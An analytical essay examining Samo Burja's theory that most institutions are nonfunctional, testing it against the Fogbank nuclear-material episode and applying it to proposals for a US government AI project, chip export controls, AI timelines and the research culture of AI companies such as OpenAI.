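# Samo Burja on nonfunctional institutions and the capacity to govern AI

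## Burja's theory of why most institutions do not work

Samo Burja is a Slovenian writer on institutions and the founder of Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that analyzes institutions for clients in North America and Europe, according to the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. Burja told The New Modality's *Tiny Interview* that this work is usually in political risk. The firm also sells a subscription newsletter that profiles companies, agencies and the people who run them.

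Burja uses "institution" to mean any lasting arrangement that coordinates people, such as an agency, a company, a university or a church. He argues that most institutions do not do what they claim to do, and that each of the few that do is the work of an unusually skilled designer, whom he calls a founder. The theory matters for artificial intelligence because almost every plan for governing advanced AI gives the job to an institution and assumes that the institution will work. Burja's main extended discussion of AI is a 2024 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, but the theory is older and covers institutions of every kind.

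Burja set out the theory in a short essay, *Functional Institutions are the Exception* (2018), and in *Great Founder Theory*, a book-length manuscript published online. He argues that founders matter because of the institutions they leave behind. An institution can keep coordinating thousands of people when its founder is away or has died, and other people copy it. The manuscript's title can suggest the old "great man" theory of history, but in that theory heroes shape events directly.

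### The argument

A functional institution achieves its stated purpose and can adapt when conditions change. To do that, its many parts have to fit together, including who makes decisions, how newcomers learn the work, what earns a promotion, and where the money comes from. Burja thinks that good intentions rarely produce that fit, and that adding parts gradually rarely does either. Someone has to understand how the parts affect each other and deliberately put them together, which few people can do.

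As part of his evidence, Burja writes that any given type of institution has "some organizations that outperform the others by orders of magnitude". Economists have measured something similar and found a large but smaller gap. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* reports that a factory near the top of a narrowly defined American industry produces about twice as much as one near the bottom from the same inputs. Competition between factories in the same industry should shrink the gap, however. Burja's claim may hold up better where competition is weak, or where one organisation does what no other has yet managed, but it would still need numbers to support it.

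Burja thinks the world runs as well as it does, even with so few functional institutions, because people imitate the ones that work. They copy the visible parts, such as titles, committees and procedures, but seldom the understanding that made those parts useful, because much of it was never visible. The copies do worse than the original but often better than nothing, so they spread, and a few good designs end up supporting many mediocre ones.

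Burja also argues that the institutions around us work at all because they are the ones that survived selection, "not because humans are particularly good at making them work". An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose people start 1,000 institutions, of which 50 are functional. Over the next fifty years, 60% of the functional ones and 10% of the rest survive, leaving 30 functional institutions and 95 nonfunctional ones. An observer would then find that 24% of institutions are functional and might conclude that founders succeed about a quarter of the time, when the real rate was 5%.

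The same arithmetic shows a tension in the theory. Burja also says that nonfunctional institutions can last for generations, keeping their forms, budgets and reputations. If half of them survive the fifty years instead of a tenth, the survivors are 30 functional institutions and 475 nonfunctional ones, so only 6% work. Survival is therefore decent evidence that a restaurant works, but poor evidence that an institution does if its income does not depend on results. Both of Burja's claims can be true, but of different institutions, so anyone applying the theory has to ask who would stop funding an institution if it stopped doing its work.

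Finally, Burja argues that founding a functional institution is much easier than repairing a nonfunctional one. A founder chooses the people and the rules together, whereas a reformer inherits staff who have built careers on the present arrangement. Often, nobody left at the institution remembers what its procedures were for.

Of Burja's claims, this one has the best outside evidence against it, though that evidence is mixed. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants and raised their productivity by 17% in the first year, so ordinary firms can improve without a new founder. When the researchers returned eight or nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices. Among the main reasons were that managers had left and directors had no time, which is consistent with Burja's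 theory. However, the plants were still ahead of those that had received no help. Testing his claim would also require comparing the success rate of repairs with that of new organisations, most of which fail too, and nobody has made that comparison.

### How an institution outlives its knowledge

Burja's account of institutional decay starts with how knowledge is passed on. In a living tradition, each generation passes on a skill together with the understanding behind it, so the next generation can correct mistakes and extend the work. In a dead tradition, people inherit the outward forms, such as texts, rituals and checklists, and can repeat them without knowing why they work. Repetition is good enough while conditions stay the same, so a dead tradition can look healthy for a long time, and the people inside it may sincerely believe they understand what they are doing.

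At the top of an institution, the same difficulty becomes what Burja calls the succession problem. A successor needs both the skill and the power to run the institution. One who has only the power can do no more than keep the existing procedures going, while one who has only the skill can see what is wrong but do little about it, and may well leave to start something else. Burja thinks skill and power are seldom both passed on successfully, so he expects functional institutions to decay within a few changes of leadership.

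Burja distinguishes owned power from borrowed power. Owned power is hard for anyone to take away, such as a controlling block of votes in a company or a rare skill. Most jobs confer borrowed power, which whoever granted it can withdraw. A founder tends to own power, while an appointed successor usually borrows it. Even an able successor behaves differently as a result, because departing from precedent is risky when a board or minister can remove them at will.

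Burja uses the term "live player" for a person or tightly coordinated group that can do things it has not done before, and "dead player" for one that works from a script and cannot. A live player can be as small as three people in an office, and a dead player may have an enormous budget and carry out its script very well. An institution with a live player in charge can change course. Without one, it keeps hiring, spending and publishing annual reports until it meets a problem the script does not cover.

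### Fogbank

Burja's example of lost knowledge is Fogbank, a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. In Palladium's *Why Civilizations Collapse* (2024), he writes that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed "ten years and millions of dollars" to re-engineer something its staff in the 1980s knew how to make. He adds that such losses become the rule in a dysfunctional society.

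The fullest public record is an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the government stopped making Fogbank in the 1990s and dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot line. In 2000 NNSA began refurbishing the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed Fogbank again. By then the agency no longer knew how to make it, because it had kept few records in the 1980s and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left.

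NNSA saw the danger at once and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, two years before it would need the material in quantity. It also planned to practise on the pilot line until the plant opened, and to consider developing a substitute. The plant opened about a year late. The pilot line ran short of money after 2003 because NNSA had moved funds to other warheads, and the line later did less work than planned. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because the agency, having made Fogbank before, was confident it could do so again.

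In March 2007 the final batches were found to have problems. A crash effort named "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million, including $22 million for the production problems and $23 million for the substitute, which NNSA had taken up again. The other $24 million kept an assembly plant in Texas on stand-by, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

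NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to produce it, in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It described the usual troubles of starting up a complex process, "further complicated" by the retirement of experienced staff. The denial is hard to credit, because by GAO's account NNSA had recognised when it drew up its plan that it lacked the necessary knowledge, expertise and facilities. The agency's better point was that the problem was over, as it had been making usable Fogbank since the spring of 2008.

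That date makes Burja's "ten years" look imprecise. Usable Fogbank came about eight years after the W76 programme started, and for most of that time there was no full-scale plant. The new plant opened around the spring of 2006 and took roughly two years to produce usable Fogbank, which is how long NNSA had originally estimated it would need. GAO noted that the plant's one-year delay in opening almost exactly matched the programme's one-year delay. The $69 million was a little over 2% of what NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost.

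Arms-control specialists therefore blamed the Fogbank affair on bad management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued at the time that GAO's findings showed a terribly mismanaged programme rather than a lack of technical expertise. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also thought NNSA had managed Fogbank badly, and treated the production worries as resolved. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group Nukewatch, recalled that people had cited the loss as a reason to design new warheads.

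This counts against the simplest version of the Fogbank example, in which a forgotten recipe explains everything, but the management failure fits Burja's theory rather well. NNSA had just been through a troubled refurbishment of another warhead, the W87, and, as GAO noted, had recorded the lesson that having made something once does not guarantee being able to make it again. Yet it assumed it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before. An agency that has the right lesson in writing but cannot act on it is close to what Burja means by a dead tradition. The W76 programme manager was also responsible for a programme that depended on a new plant, but had no authority, not even borrowed power, over the plant's construction and could only pass complaints upward, where they stayed unresolved.

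The cause of the trouble fits the theory less well. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, published in 2009 by Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, reported that modern cleaning methods were removing an impurity from a starting material, and that the finished product needed it. The workers of the 1980s did not know this and made good Fogbank without fully understanding why it was good. The original shop was therefore less of a living tradition than Burja's telling suggests. Continuing to make Fogbank would have helped, but better records of what the staff believed might not have made much difference.

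### Telling a functional institution from a nonfunctional one

Burja offers several ways to tell whether an institution works. The simplest is to ignore its prestige and compare what it does with its stated purpose. Another is to check whether it has recently succeeded at something outside its script. He also looks for tight coordination and for a living tradition, which is evident when current members can produce new results as good as the old ones and explain them. City Journal's *Heal Thyself*, an essay on the same question, adds paralysis in decision-making as a sign of failure, citing the US Congress, which it describes as responsive in the 1960s but gridlocked now.

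A script works until conditions change, so in calm conditions a dead player looks much like a live player with no reason to do anything new. Doing something new is good evidence that a player can, but not doing so proves little. If an institution exists to prevent a rare disaster, its output may look the same whether or not it works, until the disaster comes.

The Fogbank case suggests the position is better than that, at least for knowledge. NNSA got the right answer seven years before the bad batches by asking whether the records existed and whether anyone who had done the work was still employed. A small trial on the pilot line was even more useful, because it showed that certain techniques strongly affected quality, and NNSA adjusted the process. So it is possible to test a tradition before relying on it, by asking the people who inherited it to make a small amount of the product.

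Judging a whole organisation in advance is harder, although the W76 managers could be judged on their record. GAO reported in December 2000 that design and production problems with the W87 had added over $300 million in costs and caused about two years of delay. It blamed inadequate management and unclear leadership in the same part of the department, and repeated the warning in 2003. Anyone who compared past performance with stated purpose could have predicted that the W76 would run into problems, though not which ones.

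An observer cannot trust the official measure of success. NNSA finished another refurbishment, of the B61 bomb, on schedule in November 2008, which made it the better of the two programmes by that measure. GAO found that NNSA had met the schedule because some of the objectives had changed, it could reuse an old part, and the number of bombs had fallen to less than a third of the original plan. GAO also found that the unit cost had almost doubled. The refurbished bombs still did not meet all their objectives.

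Burja's division of institutions into functional and nonfunctional also handles mixed cases badly, and no sign can fix this. NNSA lost a capability, mismanaged its recovery, recovered it anyway, and then planned to make up the lost year by the original end date. Burja defines a functional institution as one that achieves its purpose and adapts, and NNSA did so, late and at some cost. The two-way division also makes the theory hard to refute, since an admirer can credit any recovery to a live player hidden somewhere inside the institution and attribute any failure to the institution's being dead. To prevent this, someone has to judge the institution and record the judgment before the outcome is known.

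### Objections, and Burja's reply

When Burja posted the 2018 essay on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI, one reader complained of "interesting points, sorely lacking positive and negative examples". Another thought the essay needed a review because it made many bold claims in quick succession, supported them mostly with anecdotes and simple statistical or economic models, and sounded ambitious and wise. This second reader agreed with much of the essay and thought it unreasonable to demand full rigour of every post, asking only that a post be able to survive an examination.

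Burja conceded part of this criticism, replying that the essay was "quite compressed" and that the evidence was in the pieces and books it linked to, which he called necessary reading. He had placed it about halfway through his book draft for that reason. He defended his style, arguing that the best proof is the simplest valid one and that academic writers go too far in displaying their diligence, which is easy to fake.

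Burja is right about the homework, but the analogy with proof does not suit his claim. He says that most institutions are nonfunctional, and reasoning alone cannot establish how common something is without a sample. His longer writings supply more cases, but he picked them, often because they had already turned out spectacularly well or badly. Fogbank, for example, is well known because it went wrong, while the materials that NNSA kept making without incident get little attention.

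The other worry is that founders succeed by luck. If they succeed by skill, Mark Zuckerberg or Larry Page should be able to start again without their money and names and build a second company as large as the first, and it is reasonable to doubt that they could. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), by Paul Gompers and colleagues, looked at more modest successes. It found that founders of venture-backed companies who had succeeded once were more likely than first-time founders to succeed with their next company, though about 70% of them still did not. This is evidence that skill plays a role, but much weaker evidence that it accounts for the very largest successes, because founders who have had one of those have usually had only one.

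### The share-price claim

In 2025 Bismarck claimed that shares of the live-player companies it had profiled had beaten the market. This is a better kind of evidence than anecdote, and closer to a test, because Bismarck does not set share prices and its published profiles are dated.

How much it shows depends on choices that can easily produce a win by themselves. Returns have to be measured from the day each profile appeared, since a firm that profiles famous successes and counts their earlier rise will always do well. The list has to cover every company that Bismarck called live, including those that failed. The benchmark matters most. Large American technology companies led the market in the years before 2025, and several of them, including Nvidia and Meta, still had founders in charge. A basket weighted towards such companies would have beaten a broad index whether or not Bismarck could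 tell a live player from a dead one. A fairer comparison would set each company against others of its size and industry, and would also check whether the companies that Bismarck judged to be dead players lagged.

Even a clean result would be hard to interpret. A share price rises when a company does better than investors expected, so a superbly run company that everyone already admires may be a poor investment, while a nonfunctional one with a secure monopoly may be a good one. Beating the market would suggest that Bismarck notices things about companies before other investors do. Bismarck sells that skill, so it has a strong reason to publish a flattering comparison and little reason to publish a disappointing one. The method also can't be used on NNSA or any other government agency, because they have no shares.

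## Could the US government run a national AI programme?

Burja discussed this question with the host Nathan Labenz in *AI Live Players*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution published on 4 September 2024. They were discussing a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had published the essay series *Situational Awareness* that June. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by about 2030, and thought the US government would end up in charge of building it.

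### Aschenbrenner's plan

In Labenz's summary, the United States first holds China back by denying it chips and secrets, and merges the AI companies with the national-security state. The merged project then uses its lead to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Finally, the United States offers China a share of the benefits from a position of strength.

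In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that a US government AI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers in a secure location. He argues that no startup can withstand Chinese espionage, and that no chief executive should have sole command of such a powerful weapon. In another chapter, *the free world must prevail*, he argues that a two-year lead over China would leave room for a six-month delay to check that a system was safe, but a two-month lead would not.

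Aschenbrenner's essay differs from Labenz's summary on the final offer. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer to a broad group of countries, which would give up their own superintelligence projects in return. His model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Burja was answering Labenz's version, but most of his reply applies to both.

The idea has since had some official backing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended an AI "Manhattan Project". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for deeper government involvement, cites the recommendation.

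### Burja's reply

Burja works backwards through the plan, beginning with the offer to share benefits, which he thinks China would not believe. The United States let Germany and Japan rebuild after the Second World War because it wanted to contain the Soviet Union. The only country with superintelligence would have no such rival, and therefore not the same reason to be generous.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a country that is about to become much stronger cannot guarantee that it will later keep a promise it makes today. Burja's point is strongest for military guarantees and weaker for money, because an economy growing by tens of percent a year, as Aschenbrenner thinks plausible, could share a lot at little cost. Burja also said it was overwhelmingly clear that the United States had destroyed the Nord Stream gas pipelines, and that this was helping to deindustrialise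 Germany. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, which was poor evidence because German prosecutors already had an arrest warrant out for a Ukrainian diver.

Burja then questions the claim that "we" will solve alignment. He asks who "we" are, and which forces inside the US government would reach an accurate scientific understanding of alignment and then act on it rationally, by committee. The only alternative he sees is a benevolent dictator of AI, who would in effect be dictator of the planet, and this is hard to reconcile with the goal of defending American freedom.

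This objection is the closest to Burja's general theory, although he didn't spell out the connection in the interview. No agency has a script for aligning a superintelligence, so the theory implies that the project would need a live player in charge, with the technical understanding and the power to act on it. Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He calls Washington "infamously dysfunctional" and writes that he is not confident a government project would be competent.

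Burja argues that the only way to make American technology truly secure against China is to make it secure against American citizens. He expects that an Edward Snowden of AI would eventually leak it, and that the government would then have to scrub the leak from the internet, perhaps using AI to find every copy. He also thinks the law restrains powerful organisations only while several of them balance each other, so a closer partnership between the government and the AI companies would remove a check on both.

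However, keeping a secret is a smaller job than erasing one that has leaked. Aschenbrenner proposes vetting and monitoring the core research team, which is hard on its members but leaves most citizens alone. Burja fears what the government would do after a leak, and there is a precedent. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case once a newspaper had published similar material. A government might fight harder over a leaked AI model, because anyone with enough computers could run it, whereas a reader of the article would still have had to build a bomb.

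Burja's example of Western overreach is Canada, where he says people who gave $50 to the 2022 truckers' protest lost their bank accounts. The Canadian police said at the time that they had given banks the names of protest leaders and truck owners, but never a list of donors. A federal court ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably in invoking emergency powers, but the ruling came two years after the banks froze the accounts.

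### Secrecy and bureaucracy

These objections rest on a claim about decline. Burja told The Cognitive Revolution that the US government could develop secret technology well during the Second World War but no longer can. If officials declare a project top secret today, he expects "waste shielded from oversight" rather than a breakthrough. He also thinks secrecy slows science. He would therefore give as much technology as possible to American companies, even if that let China catch up three or four years later.

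The record since the war is mixed. Lockheed began full-scale work on the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1978 and flew it in 1981, and the Air Force kept it secret until 1988. The Navy's A-12, another classified stealth aircraft of the 1980s, fits Burja's description much better. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled it in 1991, after the government had spent billions of dollars and before any had flown. Auditors can sometimes examine classified programmes, as GAO's public report on Fogbank shows.

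The wartime government wasn't impressive at first either. Situational Awareness recounts that after Einstein's letter of 1939, a government committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and later ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, and General Leslie Groves took charge the following September. On Burja's theory, the credit would belong to Groves as a founder more than to the government around him. Today's government might then succeed too, if it found another Groves and left him alone. The project's success under Groves is also awkward for the theory, because an Army officer's power is entirely borrowed.

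Burja ended his critique by calling bureaucracy arguably the first misaligned artificial intelligence. People set up a bureaucracy to pursue a goal, and it ends up pursuing whatever its rules and promotions reward. The practical lesson he drew was to be careful about how the government describes the task. If it describes AI as a contest for national survival, the work will go to generals, who will ask for weapons and put safety second. If it describes AI as economic competition, officials will bargain with China over trade.

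The comparison is useful up to a point. A bureaucracy that has drifted from its purpose can waste money for decades, but it works slowly, and a legislature can usually close it down.

### Bridges, a chip plant and NASA

Burja asked whether anyone could point to a single bridge built with the trillion-dollar infrastructure bill of 2021. The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh is one. It collapsed in January 2022 and was rebuilt with about $25 million from the bill, reopening that December. Burja also spoke as if the whole trillion had been for bridges, but their share was about $40 billion. The law's $42 billion broadband programme would have been a better example, as it had not connected a single home by the end of 2024.

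The chip plant is in Arizona and belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Burja blamed its delays on things unrelated to chips, such as building codes, and he was partly right. When TSMC postponed production from 2024 to 2025, it blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. But in January 2025 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, complained that every step had needed a permit and that writing rules for the site had cost the company $35 million. Burja also said that the United States had spent $100 billion and got one plant. But Congress had provided about $52 billion for its whole chip programme, including a $6.6 billion grant to TSMC, which was paying most of the plant's cost itself. The plant began making advanced chips a few months after the interview.

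Burja says NASA has to do something in all 50 states to protect its budget, and that this is a bad way to build rockets. NASA advertises that its work reaches every state, and in 2022 its inspector general estimated that each early launch of its Moon rocket and capsule would cost $4.1 billion. But NASA also signed a $2.6 billion contract with SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts, and SpaceX first flew them in 2020. NASA has been much better at buying spaceflight than at building rockets, which matters for what Burja wants the government to do instead.

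### What Burja would do instead

Burja wants the US government to designate a special economic zone for making chips, probably in a port city, and to remove every regulation that stands in the way. The government would then buy computing hardware made there. He says the market will not do this alone, because even TSMC's chips cost 50% more to make in America, a figure he takes from its founder, Morris Chang. He also wants the country to produce far more electricity.

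Burja proposes a research agency for AI modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky technology. No ideology could supply more than half its staff. One ideology he would limit this way is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many members working on AI risk. He argues that people who weigh everyone's welfare equally are only incidentally loyal to the United States. He would put the same limit on the movement's opponents, who want to speed up AI. He recommends competing with China economically rather than militarily, and expects the competition to take fifty years.

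Even a state as weak as the one Burja describes might be able to buy things and waive rules, which take less skill than running a laboratory. NASA's contract with SpaceX shows that the government can still be a good customer. The zone is harder because Congress would have to favour one place over all the others, and Burja's complaint about NASA is that Congress won't do that. He called the zone politically difficult himself and was not sure which president would have the political capital for it.

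The AI DARPA can be judged partly on the government's earlier copies of DARPA. If Burja's theory is right, a copy would reproduce the visible parts, such as programme managers on short contracts, but miss what made them work. The homeland-security version, set up in the early 2000s, never gained much of a reputation. The energy version did better, and the National Academies concluded in 2017 that it was making progress and did not need reform. That suggests a copy can work, at least when Congress gives it money and some independence. The ideological limit looks less practical, since someone would have to decide who counts as an effective altruist, and applicants could stop using the label.

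### Have chip controls helped Chinese chipmakers?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Burja called the ban too little, too late, and said it amounted to a subsidy for Chinese manufacturers. If Chinese companies can buy only a weakened Nvidia chip, a Chinese rival only has to beat that chip. The ban also gave Beijing reason to treat making its own chips as a national priority.

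Much of this has happened. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon reported that its revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than forty times that of a year earlier. That October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Two more designers, Moore Threads and Biren, went public in December 2025 and January 2026, and investors rushed to buy their shares.

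It is harder to say how much of this the ban caused. Beijing had been subsidising chipmaking since well before 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. It could therefore have protected its own chip industry without an export ban.

Burja also left out the restrictions that the United States and its allies placed on the machines that make chips. These limit how many chips Chinese manufacturers can produce for the customers that the ban on chips creates. Situational Awareness had described the number of chips China could make as a critical open question. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in giving a low number, but his figure was well below the million or more weakened chips that the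 research firm SemiAnalysis had expected Nvidia to sell to China in 2024. Up to early 2026, Chinese chipmakers could not make enough chips for the customers the controls had given them.

### How soon superintelligence might arrive

Burja conceded that trying to slow China down might make sense if superintelligence were five years away, but not if it were 20 or 200 years away. He offered to bet anyone that it would not arrive within five years, that is, before September 2029.

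Burja was sceptical partly because of how AI agents behaved in 2024. He said that a model put in a loop to act on its own would "melt down into incoherence" instead of pursuing a goal. This description is out of date. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how many hours they take skilled humans. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and were becoming harder to measure.

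Even people who follow AI progress closely have had trouble predicting it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was rough (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long.

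The software tasks behind these estimates mostly have checkable answers, and office work is often messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Burja's complaint that AI could not stand in for a human executive assistant has therefore held up better than his remark about incoherence.

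Forecasters disagree about whether that weakness will slow AI research. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He reasons that AI has made rapid progress on well-defined problems in mathematics, and that AI research is largely made up of such problems, because a laboratory can test whether a new method trains a better model. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing on such tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. He still grants that models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds back their work (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

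Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He doubts that AI can keep improving itself very far on a fixed supply of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the same chance above 50%. Burja would still be likely to win his bet on Erdil's estimate, but not on Kokotajlo's. Even a 20% chance is too high to ignore in planning.

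Short AI timelines would weaken Burja's proposals more than his criticisms. TSMC needed more than four years to get from announcing its Arizona plant to making advanced chips there, so a new zone might produce its first chips too late to matter, and a fifty-year economic contest would be irrelevant. Short timelines also turn his case for openness into a case against it. Letting China catch up in three or four years is a small loss if superintelligence is decades away, but it means giving up the whole lead if superintelligence is three years away.

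But his concession about slowing China doesn't necessarily follow. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about timing, yet Patel reports that both want the United States to stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty fanciful because either side could break out of it and race ahead. Whether to slow China depends on both how much time is left and whether a treaty could hold.

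The commitment problem remains on any timetable, and a short one makes Burja's question about who "we" are harder to answer. A government with two years would have to find someone like Groves quickly. That person would then have to make judgments about alignment, and AI models have improved fastest on well-defined tasks, which these judgments are not. Aschenbrenner answers that leaving superintelligence to startups would be worse. Burja did not make that comparison in the interview, and even if the government would do the job badly, a company might not do it better.

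## Are AI companies functional institutions?

Burja would rather see AI developed by American companies than by a secret government project, but he doesn't admire many of the companies. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that most of them were losing money quickly and would fold within a few years, leaving only those backed by a very large company such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. He thought that even OpenAI, which had produced the great success of the period, was losing what had made it work.

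### OpenAI before and after ChatGPT

In Burja's account, OpenAI began as something like a very well-funded university department. Sam Altman and Elon Musk recruited the best AI researchers they could and in effect gave them tenure. The researchers published papers instead of making products, and people made fun of the company for it. Then ChatGPT became a hit in late 2022, and what Burja calls the dream team split up. He names Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who left in 2024, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Burja thinks that if ChatGPT had flopped, the team would still be together and the field would be making more theoretical progress.

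The dates don't fit this story well. ChatGPT may have hastened the break-up, but the break-up began earlier. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and in 2020 it began selling access to its GPT-3 model. Amodei left at the end of 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic with several colleagues.

### Scientists, compute and universities

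Burja said he would bet on the company with the best AI scientists over the one with the most compute, the chips and electricity that training requires. By scientists he means people who want to know what intelligence is, such as Sutskever and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, not software engineers. He thinks someone could list about 90% of the researchers likely to overturn the field's present methods and count how many work at each company. Bismarck's newsletter has since published profiles of individuals, including Sutskever, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a series called "AI 2026".

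His reason is that nobody has a good theory of why large AI models work. The scientists he interviewed disagreed with each other. He therefore regards a big training run as an experiment, like a run of a particle accelerator, and thinks adding compute could stop helping at any point. In his comparison, investors were paying for accelerators and experimenters while neglecting theoretical physicists.

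Burja also thinks commerce and science conflict, because a business has to promote its current approach while a scientist tries to prove it wrong. Universities once protected scientists who did that, but in his view they now train students to be agreeable, and after ChatGPT the AI companies "strip-mined" them of good AI scientists.

AI researchers have been moving from universities to industry. Stanford University's AI Index reported that about 71% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. But Burja went further and said that no truly deep researchers were left in universities, and a counterexample came up in the interview. Labenz was excited about state-space models, an alternative to the transformer design behind most chatbots. The best-known one, Mamba, came from Albert Gu at Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao at Princeton in 2023.

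Google complicates the claim about commerce. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, while working for one of the world's most profitable companies. Burja can answer that Google, as he also said, has money to burn. A company with a secure income can leave its scientists alone, so the conflict may be worst at companies that need revenue soon.

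Sutskever has come to a view close to Burja's. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research from 2026. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* reported that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, intended to keep commerce out of its research. The company had raised $3 billion, so even one built around scientists needed a lot of capital.

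### Did progress slow down?

No one can observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had flopped, but if OpenAI's research culture was decaying, the company should have stopped producing new ideas, and it didn't. Eight days after The Cognitive Revolution published the interview, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o1's successor, o3, with the older GPT-4o. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet o3 scored 149 on a general measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

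OpenAI had the idea first. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the pace of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, while Anthropic's did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Burja could reply that the dream team deserves the credit. The news site The Information reported in November 2023 that Sutskever had led the early work and that his colleagues Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had built on it.

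OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 are impressive but less relevant. In October the company released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces. A company that can produce these results is plainly not in decline, but they don't supply the theory of AI itself that Burja complained was missing.

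Pretraining loss is a more relevant measure. It shows how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' uncertainty about the next piece of text shrank by 2% a year before that date and by 14% a year afterwards.

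The record begins with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the slow years that came right after ChatGPT. This limits how much a defender of Burja can infer from those years. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a mundane explanation for the break: OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used its spare compute. On that account, OpenAI got stuck and recovered, as Burja says a functional institution can.

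Pachocki published the figures. He had joined OpenAI in 2017 and succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. Burja had said in the interview that people who worked alongside the dream team before it became famous were underrated, and that other companies should poach them. Pachocki was one of those people, and OpenAI kept and promoted him. OpenAI seems to have handled the succession well, at least in passing on the skill, and Burja's remark about underrated colleagues predicted events better than his story of decay did.

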